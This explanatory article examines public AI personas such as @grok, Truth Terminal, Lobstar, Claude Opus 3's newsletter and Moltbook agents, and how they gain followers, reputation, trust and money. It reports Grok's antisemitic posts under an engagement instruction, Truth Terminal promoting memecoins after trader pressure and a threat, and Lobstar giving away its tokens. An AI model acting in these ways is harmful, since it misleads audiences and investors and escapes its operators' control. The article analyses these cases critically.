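# Public AI personas that accumulate followers, reputation and trust

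## What a public AI persona is and what it can accumulate

A public AI persona is a character that keeps the same name over time and whose public posts or speech come largely from an AI model. It may be a chatbot that answers in public threads, a streamer with a synthetic voice, a fashion model who exists only in generated pictures, or a software agent that offers code to other people's projects. The form grew out of the computer-drawn influencer. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) traces that kind of influencer back to Miquela, a character created by the Los Angeles start-up Brud, who began posting on Instagram in April 2016. Early characters of this kind needed 3D artists for every image. From 2023, generative models made the pictures cheap to produce, and language models could draft the captions and replies. Truth Terminal (an X account with an AI-written voice), Neuro-sama (an AI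 character that streams on Twitch) and the agents on Moltbook (a forum built for AI agents) all depend on language models for what they say.

### Model, persona, account and operator

People often use one name for four different things. On the social platform X, @grok is a chatbot that replies when someone tags it. The model is the trained AI system that produces its text. The persona is the character readers meet, which is called Grok and is rather jokey. (AI researchers also use "persona" for a role inside a model, such as the helpful assistant, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) does. Here it means the public character.) The account is the registered identity on X, with its handle, posting history and followers. The operator is xAI, the company that controls the account, software and money.

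The model behind the @grok account on X changed in July 2025. CBS News reported that xAI released Grok 4 a day after Grok 3 had been posting there. In July 2026 the company announced Grok 4.5, and by then, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*, xAI had become the AI arm of SpaceX. Users did not have to follow @grok again after these changes. The tracking site LunarCrush showed the account with about 8.5 million followers in April 2026. According to a statement from the @grok account, reposted by the website *groks instructies*, xAI tests each new version of the model before connecting it to @grok.

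The same separation matters when assigning blame. On July 8, 2025, the account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company blamed code that was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", according to a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company had an interest in clearing its model, and had launched a new one at most four days earlier. But its explanation fits how such personas work, because much of a persona is text that the operator supplies.

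*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) gives some evidence of how much a persona depends on its written description. It describes agents whose character was set in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. While the description stayed there, there were no failures in 46 trials. A software quirk then dropped it from resumed conversations but kept the conversation history. Rich human conversation could still keep an agent in character, but a single automated check-in message could lead it to identify itself as the underlying software. After further conversation, only 1 of 18 agents without the description still spoke as the persona, compared with 17 of 17 that had kept it. Some of those that no longer spoke as the persona still chatted quite normally, so an audience might not notice.

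The model running a persona also affects how much attention the persona gets. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built personas from the names, bios and old posts of real Moltbook agents, placed them in a simulated social network, and rotated which model ran which persona. The same persona drew 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss-20b ran it and 8.9 when Magistral-Small did. In networks that mixed four models, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post and the persona 5.6%. The readers were also fairly small models, so the figures may not carry over to human audiences. But they do suggest that an operator who swaps a persona's model keeps its existing followers and may change how quickly it attracts new attention.

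### Followers, audience, reputation, trust and ties

Followers are the accounts that subscribe to a persona's posts. Because the platform counts them, they are the easiest of these gains to measure and to overrate. A persona can lose followers one at a time as they unfollow, or all at once if the platform closes its account. Followers can also pass to a new owner with the account or the company behind it. Dapper Labs, a digital collectibles company, bought the start-up Brud in October 2021, and Rijo cites a report that Brud had reached a valuation of $125 million. That valuation covered the whole business, so it doesn't give a price per follower.

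The audience is whoever sees and responds to the posts. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) sampled 41,735 English-language interactions with @grok between August and November 2025 and found that half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. Replies inside other people's conversations are harder to see than posts at the top of a follower's feed, but 20 views is still very few for an account with millions of followers. An audience can vanish without anyone unfollowing if the platform changes how it ranks posts. An operator can sell advertisers temporary access to it, but someone who buys the account has to win the audience again with the next post.

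Reputation is what others believe about a persona's likely conduct, based on its record. The usual measures only approximate those beliefs. They include ratings, lists of completed work, and karma, a running score that a forum gives an account based on other users' votes. Bad conduct damages reputation, and deleting the evidence may not repair it. Newspapers had already quoted the July 2025 posts when xAI deleted them. When an account is sold, the buyer gets its score and record, although they describe what the persona did under a different operator. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats reputation as having continuing value, which an agent can preserve or give up for a immediate gain by cheating the people who currently rely on it. An agent that can easily take on a new identity may not suffer the loss of reputation for long.

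People trust a persona when they are willing to rely on it even though it could let them down, which goes further than having a good opinion of it. The best measure of trust is what people put at risk, such as money they send, access they grant, or a claim they repeat because the bot confirmed it. Requests are a weaker sign, but there are a lot of them. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* describes a working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, who found 447,083 posts asking Grok to fact-check another post between March and September 2025. Some of those users presumably wanted an ally in an argument more than an answer. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) cites the same three researchers' finding that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time. So people may trust a persona much more than its accuracy warrants. Nobody can sell trust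 itself, since each person decides whom to rely on, but a new owner can exploit it until people notice the change of owner.

Social ties are the relationships that form around a persona. Many are parasocial, meaning that followers feel close to a character that does not know them individually. Researchers can measure these ties by using questionnaires, counting return visits and gifts, or asking what people would give up. One person interviewed for *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) would rather have lost ChatGPT than a personalised agent. The paper also compares Liv, an agent with a name, a face and a personality, with plain Claude on the same model, and finds that the experience differed. But Liv could also carry out tasks and stayed present on WhatsApp between sessions, so this does not show that the name and face alone made the difference. The paper offers the comparison only as an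 illustration.

A large following does not guarantee ties of this sort. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) compared Grok's replies with human replies in the same threads, across more than a million posts. Grok's replies drew an estimated 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. The researchers guess that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a verifiable identity reduce engagement, but they did not test this. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the users in their sample had called on Grok just once. Some of those users must have called on it again outside the sample, but the pattern looks more like consulting a reference source than forming a friendship.

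Ties are also the hardest of these gains to transfer. *Synergy* (2026), a paper on agents for the open web, argues that users treat continuity as an implicit contract and feel a loss when it is broken. If that is right, a buyer who keeps the character's voice will probably keep many of the ties, while one who rewrites the character will lose them, and users will no longer feel that it is the same character.

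Followers, reputation and trust are immaterial resources that whoever controls the account can use to get things such as a hearing for an idea, a sale, a favour or the benefit of the doubt. *The Influence Evolution* (Muñoz and Pericàs Riera, 2025) reports earnings of up to €10,000 a month for Aitana López, a generated fitness enthusiast with hundreds of thousands of followers. Rijo traces such figures back to the persona's own agency and notes that nobody has audited them. The agency collects the earnings, whatever the true sum. Unlike money, followers can be used without being used up, though some may leave if a post annoys them.

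### Why persistence matters

Suppose an agent's software discards everything at the end of a session, including the conversation, the files and the agent's name. In *Synergy*'s words, without identity "every counterpart is a stranger". A good deed in one session cannot earn the agent a better reception in the next, because nobody can connect the two.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) divides a deployed agent into a persistent part and a replaceable part. The persistent part consists of the agent's stated identity, its editable memory, and the actions and procedures available to it. The replaceable part consists of the model that does the reasoning, the software that runs the model, and the machine. Under this scheme, an agent can outlive a chat, a model version or a machine if its persistent part carries over. The experiments kept the software and machine fixed and compared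 separate installations, so they did not follow one agent through a real move. They also suggest that storing an identity does not guarantee a recognisable character. The test agents named the identity from which they descended in 48 of 48 answers when asked for it outright, but in only 1 of 48 when asked to describe themselves and where they came from in ordinary prose.

Followers are recorded in the platform's database, not in P or X, and reputation and trust exist in other people's minds. A lasting account can therefore keep its gains even if the model remembers nothing. If xAI erased every trace of past conversations from Grok's software, @grok would still have its millions of followers, and users would still hold their opinions of it. A copy with a perfect memory would have no followers if it began posting under a new, unannounced handle. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026)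 observes that Moltbook agents differ in their accumulated posting histories as well as in their prompts and their operators' aims. Losses also stay with the account, so a persona with a bad enough reputation might do better to start again under a new one.

### Influence without a wish for it

An instrumental tendency is a tendency to acquire things that are useful for many different goals. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that capable AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same means, such as money and influence. Followers and trust are means of this kind, since they help with goals as different as selling shoes and spreading a belief.

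A persona's audience can grow even if the AI has no instrumental tendency to seek influence. The operator may want the growth. A statement from the @grok account, reproduced by Willison (2025), attributed its July failures partly to an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI had a commercial reason to want engagement, and the model needed only to follow the instruction. Users may also increase a bot's reach by tagging it to settle a quarrel or sharing its posts because they are funny. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulations, gpt-oss-20b attracted extra comments whichever persona it played, an effect they link to features of its style. A model's phrasing can therefore attract attention without any plan to do so. Testing for an instrumental tendency would require observing what the AI does when neither its instructions nor its audience rewards gaining influence, which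 follower counts don't measure.

### Four degrees of autonomy

Autonomy here means the share of a persona's decisions that its software makes without a person prompting, choosing or approving them. Four degrees are enough to sort most cases:

1. A person writes and the AI illustrates. Staff at the Barcelona agency The Clueless design and manage everything about Aitana López, according to Muñoz and Pericàs Riera.
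2. The AI drafts and a person selects. Truth Terminal worked this way in its early period.
3. The AI posts within rules that a person wrote. @grok is the clearest case, since xAI publishes the bot's prompts.
4. The AI acts with little routine supervision. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok now both proposes and approves most edits to Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. This is an editor's job more than a social presence, so the fit is loose.

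A persona's degree of autonomy is a poor guide to how capable its model is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without user involvement, and argue that developers can set it separately from capability. For example, a developer may make a very capable model wait for approval before every post, or let a crude bot run unattended for months. The paper's five-level scale runs from a user who directs the work to one who only observes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, notes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. "Little routine supervision" is therefore meant literally, since someone still pays for the computing and can turn the agent off.

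Feng and colleagues' scale assumes a user who asks for a task, which makes it harder to apply to a public persona, because the people asking are mostly strangers. A stranger decides when @grok replies and on what subject, the model generates the wording, and xAI sets the limits. The degree of autonomy also isn't the same for everything an account publishes. The July 2025 apology appeared on Grok's own account, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributes it to the xAI team.

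## How Truth Terminal turned an audience into money

Truth Terminal is an X account whose posts come from a language model that Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, trained in 2024. Seven months after its first post, it held cryptocurrency tokens with a nominal value of $43 million, though nobody could have sold most of them for anything close to that amount. People carried out nearly every step in the process, although crypto news sites described a bot that had made itself rich.

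### The model and its first followers

The character grew out of conversations between two instances of Claude Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Early in 2024, Ayrey set them talking to each other endlessly and published the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, counts about 9,000 of these conversations. In one of them, the two models made up a religion around "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early internet. Ayrey goaded them, according to the BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025).

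Ayrey then fine-tuned Llama 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. This means he trained it further on a small collection of text, mostly his own conversations with Claude Opus. Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* puts the collection at 500 megabytes. It also included a paper about the goatse religion that Ayrey had written with Claude, according to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, a reworded TechCrunch article from December 2024. That training data is enough to explain why the bot later wrote about goatse so often.

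Truth Terminal's manner was partly an accident. Ayrey had wanted a copy of himself, but according to Pirate Wires, a coding error gave far too much weight to the moments when he had pushed Claude into refusing something. The model wrote like a crude, attention-seeking teenager, and Ayrey found it funny enough to give it an X account.

Truth Terminal first posted on 17 June 2024. The Information reports that the account had only a few dozen followers when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, followed it and began joking with it in public. Pirate Wires also places him among the first few dozen followers, and reports that the account had 8,000 by the end of its first week. If both are right, an account with no track record grew more than a hundredfold within days of his following it, and most of its first followers probably came from his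 audience.

The dates are too imprecise to settle this. Pirate Wires reports that the account opened in July and that talks with Andreessen began within a week, which doesn't fit a first post in mid-June. *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* (Walker, 2024), a Know Your Meme report, describes steadier growth among AI enthusiasts and "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. The jokes must have appealed to those people for them to stay. But humor alone doesn't explain why Andreessen followed the account, since there were many funny accounts on X in 2024 that he did not follow.

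### Andreessen's grant

Truth Terminal and Andreessen negotiated in an X thread on the evening of 9 July 2024. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot posted that it did not want to be bought, and Andreessen suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what it needed. The bot listed its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security in case it could no longer earn money. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

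Truth Terminal's request for financial security is weak evidence of an instrumental tendency, because Andreessen had already offered money and asked what it needed, and a language model will normally answer such a question with a list of needs. The bot's posts also weigh against such a tendency, because it insisted that money was acceptable only if it remained free to make fart jokes and write poetry.

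Ayrey told Walker for the BBC article that Andreessen contacted him privately to find out whether the bot was truly autonomous, and sent the money once he was satisfied. Andreessen did not answer the BBC's request for comment, but he had described the exchange on his own podcast, which ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) carries in a reworked transcript. In that account, Andreessen had a different question, which was whether Ayrey was a gifted comedian writing the posts himself. Ayrey sent him logs of the bot's conversations in the Backrooms, and these persuaded him that the model really did produce this kind of text.

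Such logs are decent evidence of authorship, but they don't show how many drafts Ayrey threw away or who decided what to publish. Ayrey said at the time that he filtered the bot's responses before posting them. So Andreessen seems to have verified that a machine wrote the jokes, but not that it ran its own affairs. The timing of the check is also doubtful. In the podcast's account, the private messages went on for months, but the grant came only three weeks after the first post.

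Andreessen acknowledged in the same conversation that he was in effect sending the money to Ayrey. About $1,000 of it went on a tool that let the bot post images, and the remaining $49,000 was unspent that October. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), his firm's summary of the episode, less carefully describes the bot as an autonomous chatbot that generates its content independently.

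Truth Terminal had floated the idea of issuing its own token, which only people who had engaged enough with the account could buy. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that users then began "farming" the bot, replying to it repeatedly in the hope of qualifying. Some of the account's early engagement therefore came from speculators. This engagement tailed off over the summer, when no token appeared.

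### GOAT and the endorsement

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token built around a joke or a public figure, and its price depends mostly on attention. In the autumn of 2024, Truth Terminal was posting about a new species of goatse, "Goatseus Maximus", and vowing to continue until it came into existence. On 10 October, an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of these posts with a link to a new coin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. Its creator had used Pump.fun, a site for launching coins on the Solana blockchain. At launch, the total supply of GOAT was worth about $4,000.

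Truth Terminal quickly endorsed the GOAT coin, calling it "a funny meme that has people excited". The Information writes that the bot promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey, but Ayrey's account is hard to reconcile with that. He told Walker that he asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned GOAT, read through the alternative answers, found them all in favour and approved the post.

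Ayrey treated the agreement among the answers as a sign of what the model wanted, but the replies to its posts may also explain it. The model's input included those replies, and people who had bought GOAT were using them to get it to talk about the coin. Ayrey complained that every one of its possible continuations had turned into coin promotion and that he would have to rethink how it handled mentions. With the traders' replies in its input, asking the model the same question five times would tend to produce the same answer each time.

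An X user then asked for a wallet address to send the bot some GOAT, and the account posted one, on 12 October according to Unchained. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024), Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, places the real take-off at this moment. He also points to swarms of bots on X that spot popular memes and promote coins based on them. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reported that the total value of GOAT passed $19 million and stood just under $300 million about a week after the endorsement. Within about a month of the coin's launch, it was above $1 billion.

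### Why traders gave tokens away

Truth Terminal never had to buy coins, because people sent them to it. Its posts reached people who trade memecoins. When it mentioned a coin, some of them bought it, which raised the price. The rise made news and brought the account more followers, which made its next mention more valuable. Anyone who already held a coin stood to gain from a mention, and sending the bot some of that coin was a cheap way to try for one.

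Sending tokens to Truth Terminal is a cheap way to promote a coin. Suppose a trader holds 10 million tokens and sends the bot 1 million. The remaining 9 million are worth more than the original 10 million were once the price has risen by a little over 11%. Someone who gives away a fraction *g* of a holding breaks even on paper when the price has risen by *g*/(1 − *g*). Even a trader who gives away half needs the price only to double, and GOAT had risen several thousandfold within days. A coin's creator, who may have paid almost nothing for the tokens, risks even less. The gift can advertise the coin even if the bot never posts about it, because anyone can look up a Solana wallet and announce that Truth Terminal holds the coin.

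Walker describes such gifts as ordinary practice in the memecoin trade, where investors send a public figure large amounts of a coin, hoping they will promote it. The volume was new. Pirate Wires reports that scammers and fans made thousands of coins in the bot's honour and tagged it nonstop. Most of these gifts presumably led to no promotion. One coin that succeeded was Fartcoin, which came out of the bot's own posts and reached a total value of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

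A threat, like a gift, could get Truth Terminal to post about a token. It once did so because an account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced its interactions with crypto accounts, so a person could still control the loop.

Ayrey, who approved the bot's posts, also had a financial stake in the coin. Lazar notes that Ayrey reported personally holding 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000 in late October 2024. Ayrey says that neither he nor the bot created the coin, and Lazar thinks he was motivated by delight at the absurdity of it all and by the attention for his research. That may well be right, but Ayrey still grew richer when the posts raised the price, and outsiders can't tell which posts he would have approved without that stake.

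### What the holdings were worth

Most of the large figures here are market values, calculated by multiplying a coin's latest price by the number of coins in existence, so GOAT's $1 billion value was not money that buyers had paid. Truth Terminal never owned much GOAT. A viral post quoted by The Daily Dot said the bot had spawned a coin worth $150 million, and many readers thought the bot owned that much. According to the same story, as relayed by the newsletter amistrongeryet, the bot's wallet held about $300,000 of GOAT.

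The bot held about 1.93 million of roughly a billion GOAT tokens, or 0.2%, according to Lazar. That was enough to make it a millionaire on 20 October 2024, when GOAT reached 52 cents, although The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* credits a jump in Fartcoin instead. At GOAT's highest reported value of $1.3 billion, 0.2% would have been worth only about $2.5 million. The bot's tens of millions came from other people's coins. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reported the change, and by late October the wallet had $8 million in other tokens and $1.4 million in GOAT.

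By January 2025, Truth Terminal's wallet contained more than 500 different tokens, according to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (2025).

| Date | Value of all GOAT | Truth Terminal's holdings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, October 2024 | $4,000 | none yet | Squiffs |
| About a week after the endorsement | just under $300 million | over $500,000 | Blockworks |
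| Late October 2024 | roughly $700 million, at 70 cents a token | about $9.4 million | Unchained |
| December 2024 | over $600 million | about $37.5 million | All Global News |
| January 2025 | not given | $43 million | Vasileva |
| Peak, early 2025 | not given | $50 million or $66 million | Walker |
| October 2025 | about $80 million | not given | Walker |

The BBC article gives two peak figures and doesn't explain the difference. It says the bot's wallet was worth about $50 million at its peak in 2025, but also that its crypto holdings passed $66 million in early 2025. The second figure contains at least one error, because the article converts $66 million to £45 million, while the rate it uses for the $50 million would give £49 million. One figure may cover a single wallet and the other all of the bot's holdings.

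A private sale in January 2025 may also explain why the two peaks differ. Ayrey sold 15 million Fartcoin to a buyer who was supposed to hold them for the long term. At the market price of $1.45, those tokens would have been worth nearly $22 million, and adding that to the $43 million in Vasileva's article gives about $65 million. The higher peak may therefore include the Fartcoin he sold, while the lower one excludes it. This is a guess, and the reporting supports only a range of $50 million to $66 million, on paper.

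More than $25 million of the $43 million paper value was in a single token, BORI, that someone had sent to the bot unasked. Vasileva writes that Truth Terminal could not readily sell the donated tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them. A memecoin's price holds only while few people sell, and a sale by the account whose favour gave the coin its value would hurt the price more than most. Ayrey still risked a tax bill based on the holdings' paper value, and his lawyers were looking for a way to assign them to the bot without leaving him with one.

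People gave Truth Terminal money for different reasons. Andreessen's bitcoin was a donation, since he called it a no-strings grant and bitcoin is easy to sell. Most of the tokens were more like unsolicited advertising fees, because the donors hoped that publicity from Truth Terminal would raise the tokens' value. Some fans surely gave out of affection, but wallet records don't show donors' motives.

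The spendable money includes the $50,000, whatever the Fartcoin buyer paid, and, for Ayrey rather than the bot, about $500,000 that investors put into his research lab, Upward Spiral. Vasileva reports no price for the Fartcoin deal, and a buyer who promises not to sell would normally expect a discount. The total received could therefore be anywhere from under $1 million to over $20 million.

By October 2025, GOAT, apparently the coin Walker means, had fallen more than 90% from its peak, to a market value of about $80 million. Truth Terminal held about 0.5% of the supply in January 2025, with plans to keep it, and that share would have been worth about $400,000 at the October value. *What Is Fartcoin?* (Rabbit, 2026) reports that Fartcoin fell 92% from a high of $2.48. The Fartcoin that the bot kept after the private sale was worth $7.4 million at the time, and would be worth about $1 million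 at the lower price if nobody has sold it.

Truth Terminal's audience held up better than the fortune. Walker counted nearly 250,000 followers in October 2025, when the account still often posted dozens of times a day. The size of the audience and the fortune in late 2026 is unclear, because that count is more than a year old and nobody seems to have published a valuation of the full holdings since early 2025.

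### How far the bot made itself rich

Truth Terminal received its GOAT as gifts, and nearly all of its $50,000 in bitcoin was still unspent. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal Becomes First AI Crypto Millionaire As GOAT Crosses $400M* gives the popular but mostly wrong account, in which an autonomous bot turns $50,000 into $1 million by trading cryptocurrency and investing strategically. The bot could not trade on its own. Lazar points out that strangers who tried to trick it into sending them money were wasting their time, because it could act only through Ayrey. Ayrey himself said he managed the wallet, according to IQ.wiki. X users were correcting the story while it spread. In a note from 20 October, preserved in Birdwatch Archive (2024), they described the bot as semi-autonomous, with a human creator who curates and posts what it writes.

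The popular account is partly right. The model wrote the posts that people found funny and produced the name that someone used for a coin, and there is no sign that Ayrey scripted either. He has said he isn't sure whether the agent is the model, the ideas, or the bot together with his own selection from its outputs.

GOAT's price also depended on the belief that an AI was writing the posts. Lazar reports that the price plunged at one point because somebody took a spelling mistake as proof of a human author, though language models can misspell things too. Traders were evidently paying for an AI's endorsement and would not have paid for the same jokes from a web designer in New Zealand. This gave everyone who held the coin a reason to play up the bot's independence.

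Lazar thinks Ayrey acted on the bot's behalf after consulting it, and that this was definitely not a case of AI acting without people. He worries more about what people and bots produce together. An exchange between Truth Terminal and another AI account, Fi, together with the coin-promoting bots, helped set off a boom that nobody had planned, and Lazar expects later agents to come from people with less noble intentions than Ayrey's. In Walker's BBC article, Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, suggests that the project points to how such tools will soon be used, "to convince people to send their owners money", with cybercriminals among the first to use them.

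Munger's reading fits the flow of money better, since a person decided on every transfer. It fits the givers less well, because most of them were speculators hoping to sell at a higher price, not people fooled by a likeable persona. The people who lost money were those who bought late. Anyone who bought GOAT when its market value was near $1 billion and held it until October 2025 had lost more than 90% of their money, and Truth Terminal's charm was only one of their reasons for buying.

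### An agent that gave its money away

Unlike Truth Terminal, Lobstar could send money by mistake. Nick Pash of OpenAI's Codex team launched the agent in 2026, gave it $50,000 in Solana tokens and an X account, and told it to trade its way to $1 million without making mistakes. Lobstar also issued a memecoin named after itself. CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* reports that, within days, someone on X asked for a donation of 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars' worth of Solana's currency, and the agent sent its entire stock of Lobstar tokens, nominally worth $441,000. The agent blamed bad arithmetic in its posts.

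The recipient sold at once and got about $40,000, or nine cents for each dollar of the tokens' quoted value. The coin's liquidity, the pool of funds against which people could trade it, was only around $300,000, so each part of the sale lowered the price for the next. The holding was about a hundredth the size of Truth Terminal's in January 2025. The same ratio can't be assumed for other coins, because their pools differ. But this was a real sale of an AI persona's tokens on the open market, and Ayrey avoided such a sale by selling his Fartcoin privately.

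After losing everything, Lobstar kept posting, collected fees and donations, and soon had $324,000 in its wallet again, while the liquidity behind its coin grew to $455,000. CryptoRank does not separate new gifts from fees or from a rising price, so the donors' share of the recovery is unknown. Donors had a reason to give to Truth Terminal, because a friendly post from it could raise the price of their coin. People sent Lobstar money even though it had just shown that it couldn't be trusted with a wallet, presumably because the blunder had made it known to far more people than competent trading would have.

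That is also why some observers suspect a stunt. CryptoRank raises the possibility that the agent staged the mistake to draw attention to its token, or that it followed a script written by its human creators. No evidence settles the matter, but the suspicion is reasonable. If the recipient was a friend, the project lost far less than the reported $441,000 and gained useful publicity.

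## How people keep an AI persona's account going

Lobstar gave away all its tokens and still had its account, name and followers the next day. A public AI persona can survive without money, but it is at greater risk if a stranger gets the password, nobody pays the server bill, or the company that provides the model withdraws it. Continuity, meaning whatever makes today's persona count as the same one as yesterday's, depends on several things that different people provide.

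| Component | Who usually supplies it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Login and recovery details | The operator, the platform, and the companies that run the operator's email and web domain | A thief can post to all the followers, or nobody can post at all |
| Hosting and bills | The operator, or the company that sells access to the model | New posts stop, while the profile, old posts and followers remain |
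| Personality and memory files | The operator, and sometimes the AI, if it has permission to edit them | Posts continue, but in another character or without knowledge of earlier ones |
| Choice of posts | A person who approves drafts, or software that publishes them directly | The account goes silent if the person stops, or publishes something harmful if nobody checks |
| Model | An AI company, or the operator's own copy | No new text arrives until the operator connects another model, which may write differently |
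| Wallets and legal title | The operator, or an organisation that holds them for the persona | Money disappears or people dispute who owns it, though the account can carry on |

Most of these failures take a while to affect the follower count, so the count is a poor sign of whether anyone is still maintaining the persona.

### Ayrey's part in Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal depended on Andy Ayrey for most of these components. He trained the model, managed the wallet and, as Walker reports, still had to approve every post in October 2025. Ayrey says his program World Interface lets the bot use a computer, including a web browser and other software, and contact other AIs. The bot reads its X feed there and drafts replies, but it can't publish them. Ayrey says he tries to pick the draft that best represents what the AI intends. If the bot drafts something truly horrible, such as a call to riot,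 he prompts it for more responses and steers it away. He says full autonomy would be easy to set up but irresponsible.

Choosing among a model's drafts gives a person a lot of control over an account, even if the person writes none of them. Ayrey told Walker, "I can't cheat. I have to let it tweet," and he may well keep to that rule. But suppose the model mentions a certain coin in one draft out of five. Someone who reads five drafts will find at least one mention about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and will almost always find a draft without one. Ayrey could therefore make the coin a regular subject, or keep it off the account, just by choosing drafts.

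The approval rule also makes the account's activity depend on Ayrey's. Posting dozens of times a day requires dozens of approvals, and if he stopped, followers would see nothing new even if the model kept drafting. Ayrey has hired a team since the money arrived, and a colleague could presumably take over the approvals, though the posts would reflect a different person's taste.

A hack showed how much else depended on Ayrey. Early on 29 October 2024, hackers took over his personal X account and used it to promote their own memecoin. He was on holiday in Thailand, and his chief technology officer and head of security had to wake him. It took him three days to regain access, though Truth Terminal's account and the wallets were safe. Ayrey says the attacker used fake documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his website's domain. Walker doesn't explain how this led to the X account,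 but whoever controls a domain can usually receive email sent to its addresses, including password resets.

Some people wondered whether Ayrey had staged the theft, a reasonable suspicion in the memecoin trade. An independent blockchain investigator published a report that supported his story and tied the attack to a larger hacking operation. The thieves had little need to control the bot itself, because traders were studying Ayrey's posts as well as Truth Terminal's for hints about prices, and his account let them exploit much of the same trust. An operator who protects only the persona's own login is still vulnerable to this kind of attack. Ayrey's team afterwards moved Truth Terminal's assets, by then worth millions on paper, to a more secure wallet.

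Ayrey set up the Truth Collective in early 2025 and was still building it that October. He plans for it to become a non-profit that would legally own Truth Terminal's wallets, intellectual property and related digital assets until the law lets AIs own property. He describes the eventual goal as a bot that owns itself, but until then people would run the organisation that owns its assets.

A non-profit could outlast its founder and keep the persona's money separate from his, which matters when he might owe the tax. To keep the account going, somebody there would also need the X login and a working copy of the trained model, which "related digital assets" may or may not include. Somebody would also have to approve the posts, a job Ayrey would have to hand over separately.

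### A newsletter for a retired model

Ayrey can run his own copy of the Llama model for as long as he pays for the hardware. Many operators instead rent a model from its developer, which can withdraw it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns customers that requests to a retired model fail and that applications may need updates to keep working. The operator then has to connect another model, which may not reproduce the character.

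Anthropic kept the persona of Claude Opus 3 public after retiring the model from ordinary service on 5 January 2026. In February it launched a Substack newsletter for the model, called Claude's Corner. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, staff interviewed the model about its retirement, and it expressed an interest in sharing "musings, insights, or creative works" outside the context of answering users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Engadget's *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* (2026) reports that Opus 3 requested an outlet for its essays, which is roughly right, although the blog was Anthropic's idea.

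Anthropic's staff review each essay and post it by hand. They say they don't edit the essays and set a high bar for vetoing one. They also decide what the model sees before it writes, and planned to experiment with very little prompting, with past essays, and with news or company updates. If they generate only one essay a week, they can steer the persona less than Ayrey can by choosing among drafts. They can still steer it through the prompts, since a model that has just read the news will probably write about it.

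The newsletter depends on Anthropic for every component in the table except the Substack platform. Anthropic promised weekly essays for at least three months and made no similar promise for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It has committed to preserving Opus 3's weights, the numbers that training produced, but nobody else can run them. Paying users can still talk to Opus 3 on the Claude website, and developers can apply for access. If the newsletter ended, any of these people could ask the model for similar essays, but they would have to find new subscribers.

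### Moltbook and its owners

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened at the end of January 2026 and was bought by Meta in March. People may read it, but only agents may post. It developed around OpenClaw, open-source software that runs an agent on its owner's computer and wakes it at set intervals. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent registers itself with a single request to the site, and a person then verifies it through email and a post on X.

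Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. It listed about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million claimed agents, an average of 88 agents per account. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) repeats this finding and adds that nothing stopped an owner from registering more agents with a simple automated loop. The database also exposed the agents' API keys, which software uses as passwords. The news site 404 Media found that a person could use the exposed system to post as any agent, so for a time no Moltbook persona had a secure login.

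Most of the 1.5 million claimed agents were only database entries. Li collected posts and comments from 55,932 agents in the site's first fourteen days, less than 4% of the claimed total, and identified 18,651 X accounts that owned agents. There were therefore at most about three active agents per known owner account. Nearly a third of the owner accounts had no followers, which suggests that some people had opened them just to register agents, so there were probably fewer people than accounts.

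### The files that owners write

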